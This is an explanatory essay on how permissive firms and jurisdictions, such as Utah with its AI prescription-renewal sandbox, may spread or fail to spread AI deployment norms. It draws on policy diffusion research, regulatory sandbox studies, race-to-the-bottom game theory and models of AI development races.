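# How permissive outlier firms and jurisdictions shift AI deployment norms

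## What a permissive outlier is and how a practice can spread from one

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve software that renews patients' prescriptions, a job that most other states leave to licensed humans. Other states might watch the trial and copy it if it goes well. They might copy it sooner, whatever the results, for fear of losing health companies and investment to Utah. Or they might keep their own rules. Matt Pavelle, co-chief executive of Doctronic, the company behind the software, said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), "We hope other states follow Utah's lead."

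Where AI rules differ between places or firms, one company may release a product that its rivals have declined to build, or one national regulator may grant licences that its counterparts would refuse. Some observers see such a step as an experiment that everyone else can learn from. Others see the start of a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards until all are worse off than if they had all kept them. A third group expects little effect, because public anger and large markets with strict rules keep the practice from spreading.

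### The terms

A *permissive outlier* is a firm, regulator or jurisdiction that accepts a practice most of its peers refuse. Utah is a permissive outlier on AI prescriptions. The term is neutral, since an outlier may be early or wrong. A firm, regulator or jurisdiction is no longer an outlier once most of its peers accept the practice.

A *deployment norm* is a shared expectation about which uses of AI are acceptable and on what conditions, whether or not it is written into law. One long-standing norm is that a licensed human is responsible for every prescription. Lawmakers seldom had to state it, and the law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state pharmacy and medical practice acts assume a human prescriber. The conditions are part of the norm, so "software may renew prescriptions" and "software may renew prescriptions if a doctor approves each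 one" are different norms, though people who argue about whether a practice has spread often confuse them.

Utah made its exception through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator waives rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) runs for 12 months. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state sandbox can suspend state requirements but not federal ones, and that it is unsettled whether software tested in one also needs Food and Drug Administration permission.

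A *spillover* is a harm or benefit to people outside the firm or jurisdiction that made a decision. If a town bans smoking in restaurants and its smokers drive to the next town for dinner, restaurant owners there gain from a decision they didn't make.

*Forum shopping* means choosing a regulator or jurisdiction because one expects it to be lenient. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by landing their cargo a few miles along the coast. Marwala warns that AI developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work elsewhere, but gives no count of developers who have done so.

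A *home-state rule* makes one jurisdiction's licence or supervision count in others. In the European Union, for example, a crypto firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. Utah's trial covers only patients in the state, who must confirm that they are there and choose a Utah pharmacy, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). A lenient decision under a home-state rule reaches residents of other jurisdictions even if their officials object, whereas officials in Nevada or Colorado can take as long as they want to decide how to respond to Utah's trial.

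### Four channels

Political scientists call it *diffusion* when one actor adopts a policy because another adopted it earlier. They mostly study governments, but Gilardi notes in *Transnational diffusion* (2012) that the idea applies equally to private actors and to standards of all kinds. Most scholars now group the causes into learning, competition, imitation (also called emulation) and coercion. Shipan and Volden define all four in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), a study of antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities.

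In *learning*, officials use results from elsewhere to revise their estimate of what a policy would do at home. Gilardi describes the ideal case as Bayesian updating, in which an official starts with a belief about the policy and shifts it towards the results seen elsewhere. The shift is larger if those results agree with one another and smaller if the original belief was firm. Learning can therefore stop a practice as easily as spread it. Officials can also learn to drop a policy they already have, and Gilardi (2016) includes abandonment among the things diffusion researchers can study.

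Clear evidence of a policy's effects is rare, so officials take shortcuts. Shipan and Volden describe one: if many governments have adopted a policy and few have repealed it, officials treat it as a success. This shortcut seems especially risky for a new use of AI, because if a harm takes years to show, nobody has a reason to repeal the policy in the meantime. Officials also learn about the political risks of a policy from the states that adopt it first. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants states to license AI medical services, as saying, "Whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows." A state that waits for the controversy to die down before following learns that a governor can politically survive the decision, but not how the patients did.

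*Competition* works through *competitive pressure*, which means following an outlier because refusing would lead to a loss. Gilardi's standard example is tax. All countries might be better off with higher rates, but each can attract investment by setting its rate slightly below the others', and if they all do this, rates fall together. With AI, the loss might be of start-ups, customers or influence. The pressure depends little on whether the outlier's practice works, since a rival's unsafe product that sells well exerts as much pressure as a safe one. Competition can also favour adoption for harmless reasons, as Shipan and Volden note, when neighbours gain from having the same infrastructure.

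In *imitation*, the follower copies someone to resemble them. Shipan and Volden distinguish this from learning by whether the follower focuses on the actor or the action. A child who sees somebody burnt by a hot stove and keeps away from it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did so has imitated. They expect small cities to copy larger, richer ones, and find that the effect of imitation fades faster than the effects of the other mechanisms. By this logic, an obscure outlier should attract few imitators, while a market leader could attract many.

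*Coercion* requires someone with power over the follower. Countries coerce each other with sanctions or conditions on loans. US states have limited power to coerce one another, and the pressure comes from the federal government, which pushed states into lower speed limits by threatening to withhold highway money. Gilardi would rather leave coercion out of the definition of diffusion, since a command from above is not influence between equals, but includes it because so many others do. Coercion can also favor permissive practices, as when state legislatures, encouraged by the tobacco industry, barred cities from passing antismoking rules stricter than the state's own. By forbidding stricter rules, a higher authority can make an outlier's permissive rule apply throughout its jurisdiction, even if none of the outlier's peers chose to adopt it.

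If these accounts are right, each channel should leave traces that an outsider can look for.

| Channel | When followers move | Reasons they give | Do they wait for results? | What they do with the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After the outlier has reported results, or has gone some time without a serious failure | Error rates, costs, complaints | Yes | Keep those that the results support and change the rest |
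| Competitive pressure | When firms, customers or money leave or threaten to | Jobs, investment, fear of falling behind | No, because waiting is what costs them | Copy the permission and trim the conditions that firms find expensive |
| Imitation | Soon after an admired peer moves | The peer's example, a wish to look modern | No | Copy the text whole, even where it does not fit |
| Coercion | By a date that someone else sets | A legal duty, a threat to funding | They have no say | Take what the higher authority prescribes |

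These expectations follow from the definitions, but some are more reliable than others. Stated reasons are the weakest evidence of why officials loosened a rule. Nearly every official who does so will mention evidence, and officials may also blame others for choices they wanted to make anyway. Gilardi reports that governments have used pressure from international lenders as cover for unpopular reforms they already favoured. It is harder to fake having waited for a trial's results before copying it. About three months into Utah's trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. A state that copied Utah at that point could not have been acting on proof that the software was beneficial without a doctor.

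Whether followers keep the original safeguards may be the best evidence of why a practice spread, and checking this only requires comparing their rules with the original ones. A regulator who has studied a trial knows which precautions caught errors, while one competing for investment has a strong incentive to offer companies the same permission on easier terms.

### Why "others followed" settles so little

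If five more states allowed AI renewals by 2028, that alone would not show whether they had learned from a successful experiment or been drawn into a race, because both explanations predict the same spread. Shipan and Volden (2008) make the same complaint about their own field, where researchers often tested only whether a government was more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours had. Learning, competition and imitation can all produce that pattern. Gilardi (2010) still judged that researchers had strong evidence that policies diffuse but usually ambiguous evidence about why.

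It matters which channel spreads a policy, because learning tends to spread policies that work, while competition can spread policies that harm everyone and imitation can spread policies to places they don't suit. In practice, the channels also overlap. Shipan and Volden observe that when a city restricts smoking in restaurants, officials in neighbouring cities get both a chance to learn from the policy and a reason to think about trade.

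Geography helps somewhat in telling learning from competition. Officials can learn from a state across the country, but competition for residents who will cross a border to shop or claim benefits mostly involves neighboring states. So if distant states with similar problems follow as readily as adjacent ones, learning becomes a more likely explanation. This test works less well for AI companies, which can move or sell their services at a distance. A better test for them may be how followers respond to poor results. Those who followed an outlier for its results ought to reconsider, while those who followed out of competitive pressure will carry on for as long as their rivals do.

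Both sides also tend to overlook the possibility that nobody followed anybody. In 1889 the British scientist Francis Galton heard a paper comparing the marriage laws of many peoples and asked how many of them were independent cases, since several might have taken their customs from a common source. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. Similar rules in neighbouring places can come from influence between them, from a shared source, or from a shock that hits them all at once, such as the arrival of a new technology like AI.

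American health policy has examples of similar rules that came from a common source. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho introduced bills in 2026 to license AI medical services. The sponsors of the Iowa bill took it from model legislation by the Cicero Institute, Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported, and Perrone found the same template behind many of the other bills, although their dates could make them look like imitations of Utah. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) dates from January, the month Utah's trial began, so its drafters could not have learned from the trial's results. It also proposes a new class of state-licensed provider, with insurance requirements, whereas Utah granted a temporary waiver. The common source can also be a government. Many states have written into law the guardrails that the federal Medicare agency set for insurers' use of AI, according to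 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and matching rules in ten such states would not mean that nine had followed the first.

Copied text can prove influence when it repeats a mistake that only copying would explain. Gilardi retells the case of Venezuela's blacklist of tax havens, whose drafters copied Mexico's law, including a reference to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Such clear evidence is rare. When two texts match without such a mistake, one has to check whether both came from a third.

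A company can also carry a practice from one place to another. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic is in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming. Either state could then adopt the practice without having watched Utah. If the company shows officials its Utah record, they may learn from the trial, though the company has an interest in making it look good. If it mentions which other states are keen to have it, the officials come under competitive pressure. The company could easily do both in the same meeting.

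### What counts as a shift in a norm

A norm has shifted when the outlier's peers change their rules, change their conduct, or stop objecting. A change of rules is the easiest to see, as when a second state permits AI renewals or an AI company rewrites its published policy. Conduct can change while the rules stay the same, for example when firms begin to sell what they used to refuse to sell. An end to objections is the hardest to establish. Critics may stop objecting because the evidence has persuaded them, because they have given up, or because they have turned to something newer. The expectation has weakened in all three cases, but only in the first has it changed for good reasons.

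All of these concern the peers, so the outlier's own next steps are a separate matter, however large. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that by October 2026 Utah, which began with prescription renewals, had added a trial in which software issues first prescriptions for acne. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this kind of scope creep, where one approved use of AI soon leads to a much larger presence than anyone had planned. The expansion makes Utah more of an outlier, but it is little evidence of whether other states have moved towards it.

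Objections have continued in Utah, where the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office on 20 April about an agreement it had not known of in advance. Perrone reports that eleven board members called for a halt. Quarles notes that some legislatures elsewhere have responded to advances in AI by stating explicitly what their laws used to assume, that a licence to practise belongs to a human. These changes move the rules in the opposite direction from the outlier.

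## The first view: an outlier is an experiment from which others learn

On the first view, an outlier is useful because it gives other states information. One state tries something, the others see what happens, and each then decides with a better idea of the consequences. A state that tightens its law after watching Utah gains as much from Utah's decision as a state that copies it. The classic statement of the idea is Justice Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), a US Supreme Court case about Oklahoma's licensing of ice companies.

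In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to make and sell ice, and let a state commission refuse one where existing plants already met local needs. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1932, during the Depression, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He admitted that nobody knew whether limiting entry into crowded industries would help. But science and invention had advanced by trial and error, and he thought that judges who forbade trials in economic policy would prevent similar progress there. In a federation, he wrote, "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

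People who quote this line from Brandeis in support of light regulation seldom mention that Oklahoma was an outlier on the strict side. Its law also built on experience, since the commission had regulated ice plants for 17 years before the legislature extended its powers. Brandeis's argument supports variety more than leniency. A state that bans AI prescriptions is as much a laboratory as one that allows them, and comparing results requires both.

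In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. In Government Technology's *Will Patchwork of State AI Laws Inhibit Innovation?* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese defends the states: "The mark the states will leave on AI regulation is adaptability." He expects them to borrow from one another and refine their laws as they learn what works. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in the same article that badly designed state laws are the biggest risk to AI innovation. His objection has some force, because a company that sells nationwide has to follow every state's experimental rules at once.

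Joshua Levine argues for permissive states in the Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025). He reasons that people can see the harm done by a product a state allows, but not what they lose when a state's rules stop anyone from building it. He therefore wants states to run sandboxes and pilot programmes, which give firms some protection from liability and show officials where the existing rules have gaps. He also blames precautionary rules for Europe's much smaller technology companies, but Europe and the United States differ in so many other ways that this comparison proves little. Levine concedes that state experiments can "bubble over" into other states, contrary to what Brandeis assumed.

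### What one trial is worth

Suppose 50 states are each considering the same new use of AI. There is a 40% chance that it is good and worth +100 to each state that adopts it, and a 60% chance that it is bad and worth −100. The expected payoff from adopting it without further evidence is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so a state that considers only its own payoff will not adopt it.

Suppose one state tries the practice anyway, and its trial publicly shows whether the practice is good or bad. Each of the other 49 then adopts it if it is good and rejects it if it is bad, so each can expect 0.4 × 100 = 40, and together they can expect 1,960.

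| What the other 49 states do | First state | Other 49 together | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the trial finds | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Wait for the result and copy only a success | −20 | +1,960 | +1,940 |
| Copy before the result arrives | −20 | −980 | −1,000 |

The trial and the safety of the practice are the same in every row. Whether the country gains or loses depends on whether the other states wait.

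The example also explains why there may be too few outliers. The state that goes first bears the whole expected loss of 20 and receives none of the 1,960. A federal grant of slightly more than 20 would be enough to get it to go first, and would be well worth it for the country. Some states go first without a grant because they are more optimistic. For example, a state that puts the chance of success at 60% expects to gain 20. Such a state is more likely than its peers to be overestimating the practice, but this does limited damage as long as the others wait for its results rather than treat its confidence as evidence.

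A sandbox reduces the expected loss from going first. If a state tries the practice on a tenth of its patients, it can expect to lose only 2 during the trial. If the practice proves good, the state extends it to the remaining nine-tenths, which is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36 in expectation. Going first now has an expected value of 34, so a state would rather run the trial than have nobody run it. But a state that waits for someone else's trial can expect 40, so every state would prefer that another state run it.

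### Too few trials, and trials that teach too little

A successful policy experiment benefits imitators as well as the government that paid for it, so local governments have a reason to leave the experimenting to their neighbours. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the starting point of *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002). *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) adds that governments that do experiment may choose trials that are of little use to anyone else.

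The model has two districts with different tastes, for instance over how much of a health reform to leave to the market. Each district picks a type of policy and then decides whether to experiment with it. Experimenting lowers the district's payoff by *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success adds 1 to the value of the policy. Both districts see both results, and each then keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbour's. The further a district's final policy is from its own preference, the more the district loses.

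Take *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the district gains from its own trial only if that trial succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so the district waits and copies. The pair's expected net gain is then 0.7 in total, compared with 0.9 if both had experimented.

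Some difference between the districts helps. If taking over the neighbour's policy would leave a district 0.2 worse off, copying is unattractive enough that both run their own trials, and the total rises to 0.8. This goes against the usual belief that federations work best when their members are alike. When two districts are more alike than this, each may deliberately choose a policy further from its neighbour's taste than it would like, so that the neighbour finds copying unattractive and experiments too. The pair would do best if each instead leaned towards the other's taste, so that both could use whichever trial succeeded.

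A state that builds its AI trial around one local vendor and a form of licence that no other state has will produce results that are hard to use elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the state made the trial hard to copy on purpose, but the loss is the same either way.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that imposes a single policy, but only after the districts have run their trials. Uniformity is wasteful at that point, because one district has to live with a policy it likes less, but the prospect of it makes the districts compete to run useful experiments. Each wants its own policy to become the common one, and a successful policy close to the middle ground has the best chance. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander calls this guidance from the central government "integral to having the laboratories working to their maximum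 effect". It helps most when experiments usually fail. When they succeed more than half the time, the prospect of uniformity can discourage trials, because the central government may discard a policy that worked.

The timing matters for AI because most proposals for a single national rule would impose it early. The ten-year ban that the House passed would have stopped states from trying stricter rules, removing the comparison that could show whether the lenient states were right.

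Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, question whether governments learn from each other as much as the first view supposes. In their model, governments know where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it works. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it also learns from its neighbours' trials. Adoption patterns in the two versions are so similar that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

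Researchers can look for two kinds of behaviour that help distinguish the versions. A government that would never have run the trial itself, but adopts the policy after it succeeds elsewhere, can't have learned from its own experience. A government that would have tried the policy if it were alone, but holds back while a neighbour tries it, is free-riding.

### What the UK's financial sandbox showed

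The best-studied regulatory trials are in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. The FCA picks firms whose innovations it expects to benefit consumers. Each firm tests its product on a limited number of customers for about six months, and a case officer guides it through the rules.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies the 118 firms that entered the FCA's sandbox in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. Because the FCA may choose firms that would have done well anyway, the paper compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, using the 56 start-ups with adequate data. After entry, a firm raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from a base of about 6%. Matching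 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered gave almost the same effect. Small and young firms gained most, and firms whose chief executive already had a background in financial law gained less. Both patterns fit the idea that the sandbox reassures investors and saves firms legal trouble. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that sandbox firms survived more often and patented more.

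These results are about money, and Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. A firm with a harmful but profitable product can also attract investors, so a regulator deciding whether to allow the same products would learn little from the 15% figure.

A second study gives the first view more support, though it found less benefit to the participants. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders but no better than they themselves had done before entering. That suggests the FCA was selecting stronger firms more than it was improving them. But after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry, and they raised more money. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that newcomers benefit from what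 the regulator has already accepted. The FCA agreed, for example, that customers of a crowdfunding platform could certify themselves as investors by taking short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to be allowed the same. The increase might also reflect a boom in those industries that attracted both sandbox applicants and other founders. Even if Hellmann and colleagues are right, founders learned what the regulator would permit, which doesn't show whether the quizzes protected investors.

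Sandboxes spread much faster than evidence about them. Around 50 countries had already followed the UK by November 2020, when Cornelli and colleagues published what they called the first evidence on whether sandboxes help firms raise money. By 2021, Hellmann and colleagues report, there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. Regulators could read the FCA's own reports and talk to participants, but most adopted the sandbox before anyone had measured what the UK's original had achieved.

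### Whether firms will pick the easiest sandbox

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. Spain started early and chose 12 projects from 44 applications for its first round, including a credit-rating tool and software for screening job applicants. With many sandboxes running at once, the EU should learn faster. However, firms choose which sandbox to use, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", or forum shopping among the national sandboxes. A national authority that wants to attract AI companies might then earn a reputation for leniency, and trials meant to reveal problems would take place where officials were least inclined to look for them.

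Ahern's own account of the Act answers much of this concern, because a European AI sandbox offers little leniency for firms to shop for. Data protection, consumer and product safety law still apply there, with a narrow exception for some uses of personal data in the public interest. A firm that follows its agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but people it harms can still sue. The firm receives a report on what it tested. The bodies that assess high-risk systems must take the report into account, but they don't have to presume that the system complies. Ahern worries almost as much that firms will not apply as that they will shop for leniency.

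The Act also says that taking part in a sandbox should have the same legal effect throughout the EU. This helps only if the national sandboxes apply similar standards. If they don't, the lenient ones become more attractive, because their reports count as much as those from stricter ones. Ahern therefore wants the European Commission to settle common rules quickly. Ahern cites no developer who has chosen a sandbox for its leniency, but the sandboxes were so new in 2025 that there was hardly any record to examine.

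Some reformers want firms to be able to choose their overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify the most advanced AI developers. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over what their users do with the models, and the rival bodies would test different approaches. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which are needed because a certifier that finds fewer faults would attract developers for reasons unrelated to safety.

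### What the view needs

American supporters of the first view often point to state trials such as Utah's prescription renewals and Arizona's driverless cars. Whether an outlier is a useful experiment depends on the following conditions.

1. Someone measures the outcomes that matter and publishes them. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, list sharing information with the regulator among the usual features of a sandbox, but what a regulator knows privately is no help to other states. Spain plans to publish technical guides from its sandbox, while promising participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets.

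2. A bad practice looks bad before the trial ends. In the example, if good practices always pass but bad ones also pass half the time, each waiting state can expect 10 instead of 40. If bad ones pass two times in three, the trial is worth nothing to them. Small, short trials are poor at catching rare or slow harms.

3. The other states wait for the results, since they lose 980 between them if they don't.

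4. Most of the harm stays where the trial is. The example can tolerate a good deal of spillover. A failed trial would have to cost each of the other 49 states about 66, two-thirds of the damage to the trial state itself, before the country would have been better off without it. A failure in a widely available AI model could exceed that, because its users may be anywhere.

5. The followers resemble the outlier closely enough for its results to apply to them. Software that works for one state's patients may do worse with an older population or different medical records.

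6. Officials are willing to learn from policies they dislike. In two survey experiments with US municipal officials, *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* found that those whose ideology set them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn from other cities' experience of it. Emphasising that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this.

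7. The outlier can stop. An expiry date makes this easier, but by then a state may have patients who rely on the service and a company with money to spend on lobbying for its renewal.

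## The second view: an outlier starts a race to the bottom

Rivals lose little by waiting for an outlier's results only if customers and companies stay put in the meantime. People who hold the second view think customers and companies usually move. Rivals would lose business by waiting, so they copy the outlier before anyone knows how its decision turned out. People tell this story about mortgage lenders before the 2008 crash, but the classic version is about company law and is more than 50 years old.

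An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and so choose which state's law governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. Roughly 60% of public companies have chosen Delaware (Bennett, Stulz and Wang 2026, *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*). Company registrations supplied an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000 (Romano 2014, *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*).

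In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that this arrangement corrupts the law. As Romano recounts it, managers decide where a company registers, so a state that wants the fees will write its law to suit managers at the shareholders' expense. Other states must then loosen their own laws or lose companies. Cary called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set federal minimum standards that no state could undercut.

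### Why offering can always pay

Suppose two firms have both refused to offer a risky AI feature. The table shows what each firm earns under each combination of choices, with Firm A's payoff first.

| | Firm B refuses | Firm B offers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A offers | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refuses, A earns 4 by offering and 3 by refusing. If B offers, A earns 2 by offering and 1 by refusing. A therefore does better by offering, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both offer and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require either firm to be reckless, since a firm that understands the whole table still offers. Some AI developers have announced in advance how they would respond to such a rival, in the competitor clauses of their safety frameworks.

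If one cell changes so that both firms earn 4 when both offer, offering still pays, because 4 is more than 3 and more than 1. Firm A goes first, B loses customers, and B follows, complaining that it had no choice. The dates, press releases and sales figures would be the same as before, but both firms would have gained. So the fact that rivals follow an outlier under competitive pressure is not enough to show a race to the bottom. The dispute is about the outcome once everyone offers.

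The right remedy also depends on what each firm earns when both offer the feature. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 1.5 on any firm that offers it. If each firm would earn 2 before the fine when both offer it, the fine makes refusing the better choice whatever the other firm does, and both keep their 3. If each would earn 4, the same fine can hold both firms at 3 instead of 4, because a firm that moves first now earns only 2.5.

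The table also includes payoffs for only the two firms. Both could earn 4 from a product that harms its users or other people, and that harm may be larger than the profits.

### Governments competing over AI

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply this kind of reasoning to governments in *AI regulation* (2025). Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either increases enforcement or tolerates it. As a last resort, companies can leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than follow its censorship laws. Since countries also compete for AI investment, companies can play one government off against another. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues see the order as an invitation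 to companies to move to the United States, which makes strict rules harder for other countries to keep.

However, they expect countries to insist on their own rules for what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere, rather than simply race to the bottom. Their greatest fear is that companies will persuade governments to harmonise on lax rules. Governments could then reach the bottom by agreement, without an outlier.

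Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a race that governments run because they have misjudged the payoffs. Abiri argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. That belief is right only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer. On whether the lead lasts, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A government that drops its safeguards to get ahead may soon have neither the lead nor the safeguards.

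Abiri denies that the outlier earns the 4 in the table. If Abiri is right, a country could keep its rules without waiting for a treaty, whereas governments in a true prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement. But a hawk can argue from the same figures that when two rivals are nearly level, a small cut in safety is enough to change who leads, and that even a few months' lead might be valuable if the leader's AI speeds up its next round of research.

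### The precipice model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculate how far safety falls when several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

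A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When *µ* is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay completely safe if that formula gives 1 or more.

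For two fully hostile teams and *µ* = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. Five such teams choose a safety level of 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. The table shows the risk for *µ* = 1 in each state of knowledge, calculated from the formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
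| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams helps in every column of the table. Adding teams usually makes things worse, and it always does in this table. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

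More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it has no other way to win. For example, if two fully hostile teams know only their own capabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, and *µ* is still 1, the weaker chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the stronger 0.4. The stronger team wins by a score of 0.4 to 0.1, so the laxest team loses but still makes the race more dangerous. The winner runs a 60% risk of disaster because it cut its own precautions in case its rival was close behind.

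If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay far enough ahead that its rivals gain nothing by trying to catch up. Its safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, the hostility between rivals, which is 1 when they are fully hostile. A leader 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Their percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no regulator, and teams cannot learn to be more careful from a rival's accident. In the model, harm comes from teams knowing how close their rivals are. On the first view, the useful information from outliers is which precautions prevent accidents. An AI developer that publishes its safety failures helps its rivals learn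 this, while one that publishes only benchmark scores mainly shows them how fast they must move to compete.

### An outlier that is honestly mistaken

Harm can also come from actors who aren't racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who could each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but their estimates of the step's value differ. Suppose the step is harmful and each of ten actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. With 20 actors, that chance rises to about 88%.

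The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, an actor who takes a step that everyone else has declined is probably the one who most overestimated its value. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm", and the rabbits became a major pest.

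Obeying the law doesn't solve this problem if laws differ between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse then applies to governments instead of individuals.

They suggest that actors in this position should be slower to act alone. They calculate how much slower for a case where true values and errors of judgement both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one actor could take the step, it should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two could, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Groups can also pool their data, or vote and accept the result. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

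One objection is that much of what people now call progress began with somebody who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who did damage. They also think earlier societies may have deferred to authority so much that the curse did some good. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them mainly on this concession.

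The 65% also depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the ten AI developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead falls towards 10%. The second is that the step affects everyone. Utah's prescription trial mostly puts Utah's own patients at risk, so the curse hardly applies to it. The curse applies much better when a developer lets anyone in the world download a powerful model, because nobody else's refusal can then undo the decision.

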